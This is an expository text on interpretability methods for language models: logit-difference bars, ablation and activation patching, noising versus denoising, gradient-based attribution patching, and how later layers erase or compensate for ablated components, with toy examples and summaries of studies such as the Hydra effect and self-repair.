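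### What a late bar in a logit difference can mean

In Rana's experiment, the last layer raised the forbidden word's logit even when the model obeyed. Plotting the layer's contribution to the difference between that logit and the logit of the word the model produced would show whether the layer favoured either word. If the bar disappears, the layer did not directly help decide between them. If it remains, the layer separated them, but possibly for a reason unrelated to the question.

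Besides entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues found a second group of last-layer neurons, which they call token frequency neurons. These raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency in the training data. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble the overall token frequencies, and these neurons move them closer to or further from those frequencies. Unlike entropy neurons, token frequency neurons change logits directly, so they have visible bars.

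Suppose "Paris" is eight times as common as "Tirana" in the training data, and a neuron adds half the natural logarithm of each token's frequency to that token's logit. The neuron then contributes 0.5 × ln 8, or about 1.04, to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Tirana". Its bar would be the same on a prompt about Albania's capital if the neuron were equally active, even though the right answer there is "Tirana".

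One neuron in the last layer of Pythia 410M makes the model less confident by moving its predictions toward the overall token frequencies. Yet it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

Choosing candidates of similar frequency reduces this problem. An analyst can also plot the same difference on prompts with different answers. If the last layer favours "Paris" over "Tirana" by the same amount whether the question is about France or Albania, its bar reflects a general bias toward "Paris". If the bar changes sign with the country, the layer's output depends on the question, though an earlier layer may have computed the answer.

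## Testing a bar by intervening on the model

Testing a bar means replacing a component's output and measuring what changes. Researchers call this ablation when the replacement, such as zeros or an average, is meant to remove information. They usually call it activation patching when the replacement is the component's output on a chosen second prompt.

### From a bar to an experiment

In Nguyễn's chart for gemma-2b, the attention output of layer 15 favours "Paris" over the other capitals. One could test that bar as follows.

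1. State a claim that the experiment could contradict, such as "When gemma-2b names a country's capital, it needs what layer 15's attention sublayer writes at the last position."
2. Choose the component and positions. The bar covers the last position only. Altering the sublayer at every position tests a broader claim, because its other outputs can reach the prediction through later attention.
3. Choose the replacement, for example the sublayer's output on "The capital city of Italy is".
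4. Run the model from that point on and let every later component respond.
5. Measure the change in an output chosen beforehand, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
6. Repeat this for many countries, including some that played no part in the choice of layer 15.
7. Do the same to control layers, such as the neighbours of layer 15 and layers with equally long outputs but short bars.

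The logit difference is usually the best output to measure. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust it most when measures disagree, partly because it doesn't change when something raises both candidates' logits equally. But it can produce false positives. If "Rome" leads before the patch, a patch that only damages the model may bring all the logits closer together, and the shrinking lead then looks like support for "Paris". Checking the two candidates separately helps expose this.

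Measuring a patch's effect by probability can miss components that suppress an answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched single attention heads of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues had studied. Before patching, the answer they tracked had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. They found both heads known to suppress that answer when they used the logit difference, but only one when they used probability.

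Ablation experiments need controls because some components affect every prediction. Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects in the first three layers of one GPT-2 experiment because the first MLP strongly influences the output regardless of the task. Running the same ablation on unrelated text can expose such components. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends testing on held-out prompts and patching unrelated states as a control.

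### The toy model, one component at a time

In the unmodified three-layer toy model, the Paris logit is 5.5 and its lead over London is 3. Zeroing each component in turn, with the scale still fixed at 1, gives the following results.

| Component set to zero | Bar for Paris | Bar for Paris minus London | Paris logit afterwards | Paris minus London afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
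| Layer 1 | −9 | 0 | 14.5 | 3 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 2.5 | −1 | 3 | 4 |

Removing layer 1 raises the Paris logit by exactly 9, as the layer's large bar for Paris predicts. It also raises the London logit by 9, so the preference for Paris does not depend on layer 1. The preference depends on the embedding, which has no bar in the difference plot.

The order of importance depends on the output. For the Paris logit, layer 1 has the largest effect, followed by the embedding, layer 3 and layer 2. For the difference, the embedding and layer 2 tie for the largest effect, and layer 1 has the smallest. Removing layer 3 lowers the Paris logit but increases Paris's lead.

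### Zeros, averages and outputs from other prompts

The choice of replacement matters as much as the choice of output. Suppose layer 2 of the toy model gets the country from an earlier position and writes (0, 2) when the prompt names France and (0, −2) when the prompt names Britain. Both prompts end with the token "is", and the other rules stay the same. On the British prompt, the difference between Paris and London is −3.

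The next table gives the difference on the French prompt after each of three replacements. The averages are over one French and one British prompt.

| Component | Zeros | Average output | Output on the British prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "is" | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Layer 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Zeroing the embedding removes the whole preference for Paris. Replacing it with its average, or with its value on the British prompt, changes nothing because "is" has the same vector in every case. The model can't work without that vector, but the vector contains no information about which country the question is about. Layer 2 adds that information, and patching its output changes the answer from Paris to London.

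Zero ablation tests whether the component's output matters at all, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation keeps that constant part and removes what varies. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a randomly chosen prompt. The replacement is then at least a vector the model has produced, but the result depends on which prompt it came from. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for each test and still found substantial variation between them.

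Patching from a matched prompt is more selective because it can only reveal components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version finds where the model represents the language of the prompt. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark. Comparing prompts that end in "the city of" and "the country of" finds those that determine which fact the model recalls.

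An ablation can also do damage by adding misleading information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, from "spoofing", in which the replacement makes later layers treat the prompt as a different one or gives them inconsistent information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant vector that does the least damage on average over the prompts. In tests on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task, the best constant for the median component did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean.

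Li and Janson attribute the excess damage from zeroing a component entirely to spoofing. That fits their aim of measuring how much information the component supplies about the prompt. But if a component writes the same vector every time, the best constant replacement is that vector, and the component scores zero even if the model fails without it. The excess damage from zeroing a layer is therefore relevant to whether the model can run without that layer.

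### Necessity and sufficiency

Activation patching can copy an output in either direction between a run on a clean prompt, where the model shows the behaviour, and a run on an altered prompt, where it doesn't. Noising copies an altered output into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the clean output was necessary to maintain it. Denoising copies a clean output into the altered run. If the behaviour returns, that output was sufficient to restore it in that setting. Zero, mean and resample ablation start from the clean run, so they test necessity.

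Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show that noising and denoising can each miss components that the other reveals. If the model gives the right answer only when components A and B both have their clean outputs, noising either one makes the answer wrong. Denoising A alone has no effect, because B still has its altered output. If either component is enough by itself, denoising A restores the right answer, but noising A alone has no effect because B still has its clean output.

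*PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of these methods for non-experts, describes a denoising test that copies an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output stays the same, the activation may still hold relevant information that the model can use only together with something the patch left unchanged, so *PatchLens* goes too far when it concludes that the information was elsewhere.

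The gap between the two directions has a simple formula. Let $Y(i,j)$ be the output measure, where $i$ is 1 if the component has its clean output and 0 if it has its altered one, and $j$ does the same for the information that bypasses the component. Noising measures $Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)$ and denoising measures $Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$, so the difference is

$$\text{INT} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)$$

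If the output is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, this interaction is 1 when the model needs both components and −1 when either is enough. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the interaction tends to be small when the two prompts produce similar activations, and that it is zero when the effects of the component and the bypass are additive.

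They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by both methods. The rank correlation was 0.996 on a verb-agreement task, in which the prompts differ by one word. On the name-completion task, it was 0.919 when they swapped the names but 0.509 when they replaced them with three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15. So a claim that one head matters more than another can depend on the direction of the patch.

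The effects of altering components one at a time also do not predict the effect of altering several together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than replacing the outputs of only the 26 heads in the known circuit.

Denoising also tends to favour late components. In another invented circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by writing toward "Prize". With random words as the altered prompt, noising shows that both embeddings, the head and the neuron are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean output already reflects what the head copied. So if restoring a late layer's clean output recovers the answer, that layer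 carries the answer, but earlier layers may have computed it.

### How interventions leave the model's normal range

Later layers learned to process the residual streams that occur on ordinary text, and every replacement can produce a stream unlike any of them.

| Replacement | What it tests | How it can leave the normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Necessity of the whole output | The component may never write anything close to zero |
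| Average output | Necessity of what varies between prompts | The average may not resemble the output on any real prompt |
| Output on a random prompt | Necessity of information about this prompt | The stream combines two unrelated prompts |
| Altered output in the clean run (noising) | Necessity of the difference between two prompts | The stream combines two related prompts |
| Clean output in the altered run (denoising) | Sufficiency of the difference between two prompts | The stream combines two related prompts |

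*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, labels zero ablation as out of distribution by construction and suggests it for cases with no matched pair of prompts. Copying in real outputs can also take a model out of distribution, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate with a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If all natural vectors lie within a circle of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible. Taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Patching one component mixes parts of two runs in a similar way.

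An intervention that pushes a vector outside its normal range is harmless if the unusual part of the vector doesn't affect later computations. It is misleading if it activates a route that the model never uses on ordinary prompts, because the expected answer may appear for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. A result produced through an artificial route may be acceptable evidence that someone can steer the model, but it is poor evidence of how the model normally works.

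*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested for this problem in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers first planted hidden routes that were inactive on all of their test prompts, so they knew which interventions relied on them. On a pronoun task, two common measures of how far a patched vector lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying patches that succeeded through the wrong route. An analyst therefore can't rule out a wrong route only by showing that the vector looks normal at the layer where it is inserted.

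In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. About 30% did in one test of Qwen2.5-7B on verb agreement. However, in that test Liu and Chen first excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal, then used an optimizer to search for a direction to patch. Copying a sublayer's complete output involves no such search, so it is probably less prone to this problem. The check also does not reliably detect unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

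### Holding later components fixed

To measure a direct effect, the analyst saves the output of every component in the original run, alters one of them, and restores the saved outputs of all the others. Only the altered vector can then change the final sum. With a frozen scale, this doesn't even require another run. If $c$ is the original output and $c'$ its replacement, McGrath and colleagues' derivation gives

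$$\text{direct effect} = \text{DC}(c') - \text{DC}(c)$$

Here DC is the direct contribution to the chosen output. If the replacement is all zeros, the first term is zero and the direct effect is minus the bar. With any other replacement, the direct effect also depends on the replacement's direct contribution. For example, if a component with a bar of 3 receives a replacement whose bar would be 0.5, the direct effect is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5.

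Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect, which is the part that passes through later components. Zeroing layer 2 of the toy model has a direct effect of −4 on the difference and a total effect of −3, so the indirect effect is +1. Zeroing the embedding has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of −3, so the entire effect is indirect.

The analyst can separate the routes by holding only some later components fixed. If the analyst zeroes the embedding but keeps layer 3's original output, the difference falls by 4, because layer 2 then writes nothing. If the analyst instead keeps layer 2's original output and lets layer 3 respond to the zeroed embedding, the difference rises by 1. The embedding therefore supports Paris through layer 2 and works against it through layer 3.

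Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used, applies the same idea to chosen connections. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing two arrangements that look alike when one patches whole components. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output changes the output only in the second arrangement.

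### Approximating many patches with gradients

Testing all 37 bars of the gemma-2b plot takes only 37 altered runs per prompt and replacement. Testing every neuron would take far more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient at every component. If $M$ is the output measure, the estimated effect of replacing $c$ with $c'$ is

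$$\hat{I} = (c' - c) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial c}$$

where the gradient comes from the clean run. The formula assumes that the output would continue to change at its initial rate all the way from $c$ to $c'$. There is a close connection with contribution plots: with zeros as the replacement, a frozen scale and a gradient that follows only the direct route to the output, the estimate is exactly minus the bar. The ordinary gradient also includes the routes through later layers.

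In the toy model, this method correctly gives 0, −3 and +1 as the effects on the difference of zeroing layers 1, 2 and 3. For the embedding, it gives 0 instead of −3. Layers 2 and 3 turn off only when the embedding changes by a large amount. A tiny change leaves $x_1$ positive, so both layers write the same vectors as before and the gradient is zero.

Real attention heads can cause the same error. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in the vectors that determine its attention has little effect, but replacing those vectors could shift its attention to another token. Kramár and colleagues address this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model. Correcting all the heads this way takes less compute than two more runs of the model.

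Gradient estimates also commonly fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the true effects are −2.0 and +1.8, for a total of −0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is −0.02, ten times too small. This can happen when later layers erase a component's output. To break up the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They use attribution patching only to choose candidates, which they then test with real patches.

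### Testing the embedding by swapping a token

Zeroing the embedding at a position removes the token. In a model like gemma-2b, whose attention sublayers have no bias terms by default, the first layer would then compute equal attention scores from that position, spreading its attention evenly over every position it can attend to. A bad prediction after this change would be unsurprising on any prompt, so it would be little evidence of why the model predicted "Paris".

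Swapping a token keeps the prompt natural. Changing "France" to "Italy" tests whether the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" depends on the country. Changing "is" to "was" tests whether the preference depends on "is", the token whose embedding has the tall bar in Nguyễn's chart. If the first swap reverses the preference and the second barely affects it, the preference depends on the country's embedding. The replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original so that positions line up between the runs.

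Token swaps can't show whether the embedding matters more than a layer. If two prompts differ only in the country they name, copying the embedding of "France" into the prompt about Italy recreates the prompt about France, so the behaviour returns completely whatever the model does afterwards. The swap shows which input token matters, and patching later components then shows where its effect travels.

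Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings instead of swapping tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, patching MLPs five layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with token swaps. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name normally give it an average attention of 0.58. Adding noise to the repeated name split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, while swapping a token preserved their usual pattern but reversed the names' roles. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps whenever suitable tokens exist, though they don't claim that results from noise are illusory.

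The choice of which token to alter also determines which components appear important. When Zhang and Nanda altered only the repeated name, they missed most of the three copying heads. When they changed the earlier names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

### When is "causally important" a complete claim?

In the extended toy model, zeroing the embedding of "is" lowers the difference between Paris and London by 3, while patching it from the British prompt has no effect. Both results are correct, so a claim that the embedding is causally important is incomplete unless it specifies the intervention, the output and the prompts.

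Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interventions support only claims about how an edit changes a particular measure over a set of prompts. One of their examples is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If altering a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer can influence refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the result extends to new ways of getting around refusal.

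A complete claim about gemma-2b might read as follows, with invented numbers: "On 200 prompts asking for a capital, we replaced layer 15's attention output at the last position with its output on a prompt about another country. The logit of the right capital minus that of the other country's capital fell by 4.1 on average, compared with at most 0.6 for the control layers." A drop of 2 from zeroing the same output would not contradict this claim, because the two experiments measure different effects.

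## When later layers erase or replace a contribution

Some components have tall bars even though the model predicts almost as well without them. If zeroing a component with a bar of 3 barely changes the logit, later components have usually changed their outputs. They may have been cancelling the component's output and stopped once it was gone, or they may have started writing what it used to supply. Rescaling by the final normalization can also offset part of the missing contribution.

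### Two ways to get a total effect of zero

McGrath and colleagues describe both cases with one small equation. An earlier component writes $x$, a later one writes $f$, and the output is their sum:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Here $u$ stands for the input, and in an unmodified run $x$ equals $u$. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged under either of these rules:

$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}$$

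$$f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

Under erasure the output is 0 with or without $x$, and under self-repair it is $u$ either way. Rushing and Nanda use "self-repair" more broadly, for any response by later components that restores part of a lost effect. Their definition also covers a component that stops erasing because the contribution it erased is gone, so "replacement" is a clearer name for the case where the output stays at $u$.

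The following table sets $u$ to 3 and adds a later component that never writes anything.

| Later component | Bar of earlier one | Bar of later one | Output change, earlier one zeroed | Output change, later one zeroed | Output change, both zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never writes | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Erases | 3 | −3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Replaces | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The earlier component has the same bar in every row, and zeroing it always lowers the output by 3 if the later component's output is held at its original value. In a plot of the intact model, the eraser appears as a bar of −3. The replacement has a bar of 0, so the plot looks the same as it would if the later component never wrote anything.

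In practice, later layers usually erase or replace only part of a contribution. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a later component erases 70% of what an earlier one writes toward a token. If the earlier component's bar is 1, its total effect is only 0.3. They count this as erasure only if the later component responds to the earlier one, because a third component could drive the two in opposite directions.

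### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of 512 entries. They had reason to expect erasure because Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that a transformer's heads and neurons produce far more values than the stream has entries, and had speculated that some components free up space by clearing what earlier ones wrote.

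To measure how much of a component's output $b$ remains in the stream $a$ at a later depth, Janiak and colleagues used the projection ratio:

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

If $b$ is (2, 0) and the stream is (1, 5), the ratio is 0.5, so half of $b$ remains. A ratio of 1 means all of it remains. When $a$ is the output of another component instead of the stream, a negative ratio means that this component writes in the opposite direction along $b$.

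On 300 samples of the training data, the clearest case was head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2). Its ratio was about 1 after it wrote to the stream, stayed there through layer 1, and fell close to 0 after the attention sublayer of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that sublayer consistently wrote against L0H2, and together they removed a median of 91% of its output. The middle half of the measurements ran from 70% to 113%, so the six heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

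L0H2 and the six heads could have opposite outputs because of a common cause, so the researchers blocked the path from L0H2 to the heads. They subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that the six heads carry between positions, but left it in the stream for every other purpose. The ratio after the sublayer was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the ordinary run. The six heads therefore oppose L0H2's output largely because they receive it. In the blocked run the ratio fell after layer 2, which suggests that later components also erase L0H2's output.

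Janiak and colleagues then measured how this affects the bars. At every position in 30 samples, they calculated how much L0H2 contributed to the logit difference between the model's two highest-ranked tokens. They did the same for the part of the six heads' output that depends on L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70. For each logit that L0H2 appeared to add, the six heads removed about 0.61 on average.

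This cancellation would be hard to find in an ordinary plot because the opposing contribution is spread over six heads that also write other things. In a chart with one bar per layer, it is only part of the bar for layer 2.

The "adversarial" examples in the title are four prompts that give L0H2 a misleading bar. The researchers found tokens whose unembedding directions align with the head's usual output, then wrote prompts that those tokens naturally continue. One prompt is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which GELU-4L completes with "bottom", 1.07 logits ahead of "top". The other three lead to "State" after "Michigan", a double underscore in Python code, and "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist".

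On each prompt, L0H2 had a sizeable bar in favour of the predicted token. The researchers replaced the head's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts, and the bar stayed about the same. When they did this to four other heads with tall bars, those bars changed drastically.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these four predictions. The replacement test alone supports a narrower claim, that the head's preference for "bottom" is unrelated to cupboards. A constant push toward "bottom" would still help that token become the top prediction if it reached the output, as a bias term would. The conclusion therefore also needs the evidence that later heads remove most of the push. Measuring how far the model's own logit difference falls without L0H2 would be a more direct test. The paper recommends activation patching alongside the bars for this reason, and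 it also recommends prompts with different correct answers.

A head can be useful even if later layers erase its output. L0H2's output stays in the residual stream through layer 1, where other components can use it before the heads in layer 2 remove it. Neither L0H2's bar nor the opposing bars measure this kind of indirect effect. The study covers one head in one small model.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

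Larger models show a related pattern in ordinary runs, without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer's output tends to oppose that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and lowest values around −0.4. Layers further apart mostly write in unrelated or similar directions. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of each model and absent from GPT-2 and Phi.

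A cosine of −0.2 is large in magnitude for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 entries. For two random vectors of that length, even −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from the expected value of zero. The models also learn the pattern, which was missing from OLMo 7B after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

To test whether each layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues varied how much of the previous layer's output it received, from none to twice the usual amount. The more a layer received, the more strongly its own output opposed the previous layer's, and the relationship was nearly linear. When a layer received none, its output could point in the same direction as the missing one, mostly in the earlier layers. They note that this resembles self-repair, but also that such extreme settings do not occur in normal use.

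The correction depends on the direction of the change. Using a linear approximation of the next layer, they found that the layer almost exactly reverses changes in some directions and amplifies changes in others by about half. They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this.

Cosines between whole vectors do not translate directly into bars, because two layers can oppose each other in most directions and still both raise the logit of "Paris". Even so, in these model families a tall positive bar followed by a negative one is a good reason to test for erasure. The MLPs oppose both the previous MLP and the attention sublayer just before them, so the correction may happen within a single layer, and a plot with one bar per layer would not show it.

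### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues published their measurements on Chinchilla 7B in 2023. For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller effect than its bar indicated. They had expected the effect to be at least as large as the bar, since removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. In the early layers, by contrast, ablation had large effects although the bars were close to zero. The two measures were closely correlated only in the late layers.

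To find out why, they recorded the bars in an intact run, ablated one sublayer, and recorded the bars of all later sublayers again. The sum of the changes is what they call the compensatory effect:

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{\text{later } i} \left(\text{DC}_i^{\text{ablated}} - \text{DC}_i^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

In the small example with $u = 3$, erasure and replacement both give a compensatory effect of 3. The eraser's bar rises from −3 to 0, and the replacement's rises from 0 to 3, so readers need the separate bars, not just the sum, to tell the two cases apart.

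Later layers in Chinchilla 7B both erase and replace earlier contributions. In one example, ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18 made the attention sublayer of layer 20 contribute much more to the top-ranked token than it had in the intact run, while the other attention sublayers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many later MLPs that had been lowering the token's logit also lowered it by less after the ablation.

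Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they are strongest. At that rate, removing an attention sublayer with a bar of 2 would lower the logit by about 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, the height of the ablated sublayer's bar accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensatory effect across the 1,209 prompts. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the logit the model recovered.

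Nearly all of the compensation at layer 23 came from MLPs erasing less. Attention sublayers contributed more when the researchers ablated earlier layers. The Hydra paper's best-known statistic therefore mostly reflects reduced erasure rather than one attention sublayer taking over from another.

Wang and colleagues had noticed that some heads in GPT-2 small start copying the right name after the heads that usually do so are ablated. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, which would teach a model to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout. They found it puzzling that a model should have protection against damage that never occurs in use, and conjectured that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would reward some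 redundancy.

### Self-repair one head at a time

Removing a whole sublayer is a drastic change, and prompts about facts are only one kind of text. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families and tested them on general text. They measured self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's own direct contribution:

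$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta \text{DC}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head has a bar of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative value for a head with a positive bar means that removing the head also reduced the total contribution of later components, so the logit fell by more than the bar.

Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair when averaged over the tokens on which each head's bar was tallest, but it was rarely complete. The amount varied enormously between tokens. In Pythia-410M, self-repair after removing a given head restored very little of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others, so that the correct token's logit went up. For some heads, the height of the bar had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head. Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule such as a fixed 70% recovery for late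 heads. McGrath and colleagues' figure should therefore not serve as a correction factor for other bars.

Part of the repair comes from neurons in the last MLP that had been erasing the head's contribution. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in that sublayer. After the removal of one late head, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct contribution in over 40% of cases. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens, so none was a dedicated backup for that head. Choosing the largest responses after the fact also exaggerates their role. Rushing and Nanda say that these responses can add up to more than the total, because many other neurons change slightly and partly cancel one another.

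### How much larger models compensate

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared compensation across model sizes on the name-completion task. They zeroed heads that retrieve the correct name and split the effect on its lead over the wrong name into separate terms:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the sum of the removed bars, and $H$ is how far the lead actually falls. $R$ comes from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict and lower it less after the removal. $B$ is the net change in the bars of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the other components.

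Compensation was weaker in larger models. The researchers compared six Pythia models at the point where the removed bars added up to 0.5 logits. In Pythia-410M, compensation more than offset the loss, leaving the correct name about 0.05 logits further ahead than before. In Pythia-12B, the correct name's lead still fell by about 0.38 logits. One reason is that the smaller model has more suppression to lose when the bars are removed. In an intact run, its copy-suppression heads reduce the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model.

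Adding up changes in bars can understate how much the responding components matter. In a test on Pythia-12B that removed bars totaling about 0.85 logits, the bars of the other attention heads changed by a net of only 0.07 logits. But when the researchers held the main responding heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by 0.88 logits instead of 0.58. Holding those heads fixed also changes what later components do, and the heads' own bars don't include that effect.

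Gupta and colleagues found a similar scaling trend in the OPT family and repair in Llama 3.1 8B, but they used only the name-completion task. Researchers first saw this kind of backup on that task, so the task may not be typical.

Studies of other networks suggest that compensation isn't specific to language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Some predictions got worse right after the change and recovered in later layers, but damage to the early layers of one model, TabPFN(2.5), usually lasted. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in an image model with changes of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated block computed. Compensation depended on what the block computed, not just on the size of the change.

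### Do backups switch on?

One ablation can't show whether a later component switched on when the earlier one was removed or had been responding to it all along. The replacement rule and the linear rule $f = u - x$ both give 0 in the ordinary run, where $x = u$, and $u$ when ablation sets $x$ to zero. They differ only between those two points. At $x = u/2$, for example, the replacement rule gives $u$ and the linear rule gives $u/2$.

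Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested the values in between. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. In each model, they found one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved those neurons step by step from their value on one statement to their value on its partner, and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the verdict at each step. (The components were mostly neurons and single directions in what a sublayer writes.) A straight line described most of the responses:

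$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

$\lambda$ ranges from 1 in the ordinary run to −1 when the neurons take the values they have on the opposite statement. A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ is a counterweight, meaning that it contributes less to the verdict when the earlier neurons strongly support that verdict, and more when they don't. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at two settings in between, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

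Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that already exists in the intact model. Their results are evidence against a sudden switch for most of these components. But they chose the 81 components for outputs that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule. A constant slope also doesn't require opposition in the ordinary run. For example, the line $f = u - x$ has a constant slope, but if $x = u$ in the ordinary run, $f$ is exactly 0 until something changes $x$.

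Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation for backup heads, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer improves the answer in the residual stream where it can. Under this hypothesis, an early head that copies the right name also removes the signal that a name is still missing. Without that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. When they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the same residual stream that the usual copying heads receive, the backups began to copy names as well, which supports the hypothesis. It doesn't seem to fit every head, however, because they report, without a systematic test, that induction heads do not appear to have backups.

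### Which measure shows importance?

Suppose a head has a tall bar, but when researchers remove the head, later components restore everything the model loses. Rushing and Nanda ask whether such a head is irrelevant, or important but compensated for.

The bar describes the run that produced the prediction, which is one argument for trusting it. An ablated model may be in a state that no input could cause, and its response may result only from that state. McGrath and colleagues warn that ranking components by total effect does not fully reflect the structure of the intact model. They also argue that a model is more likely to compensate for the loss of more important components. If so, a small total effect is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

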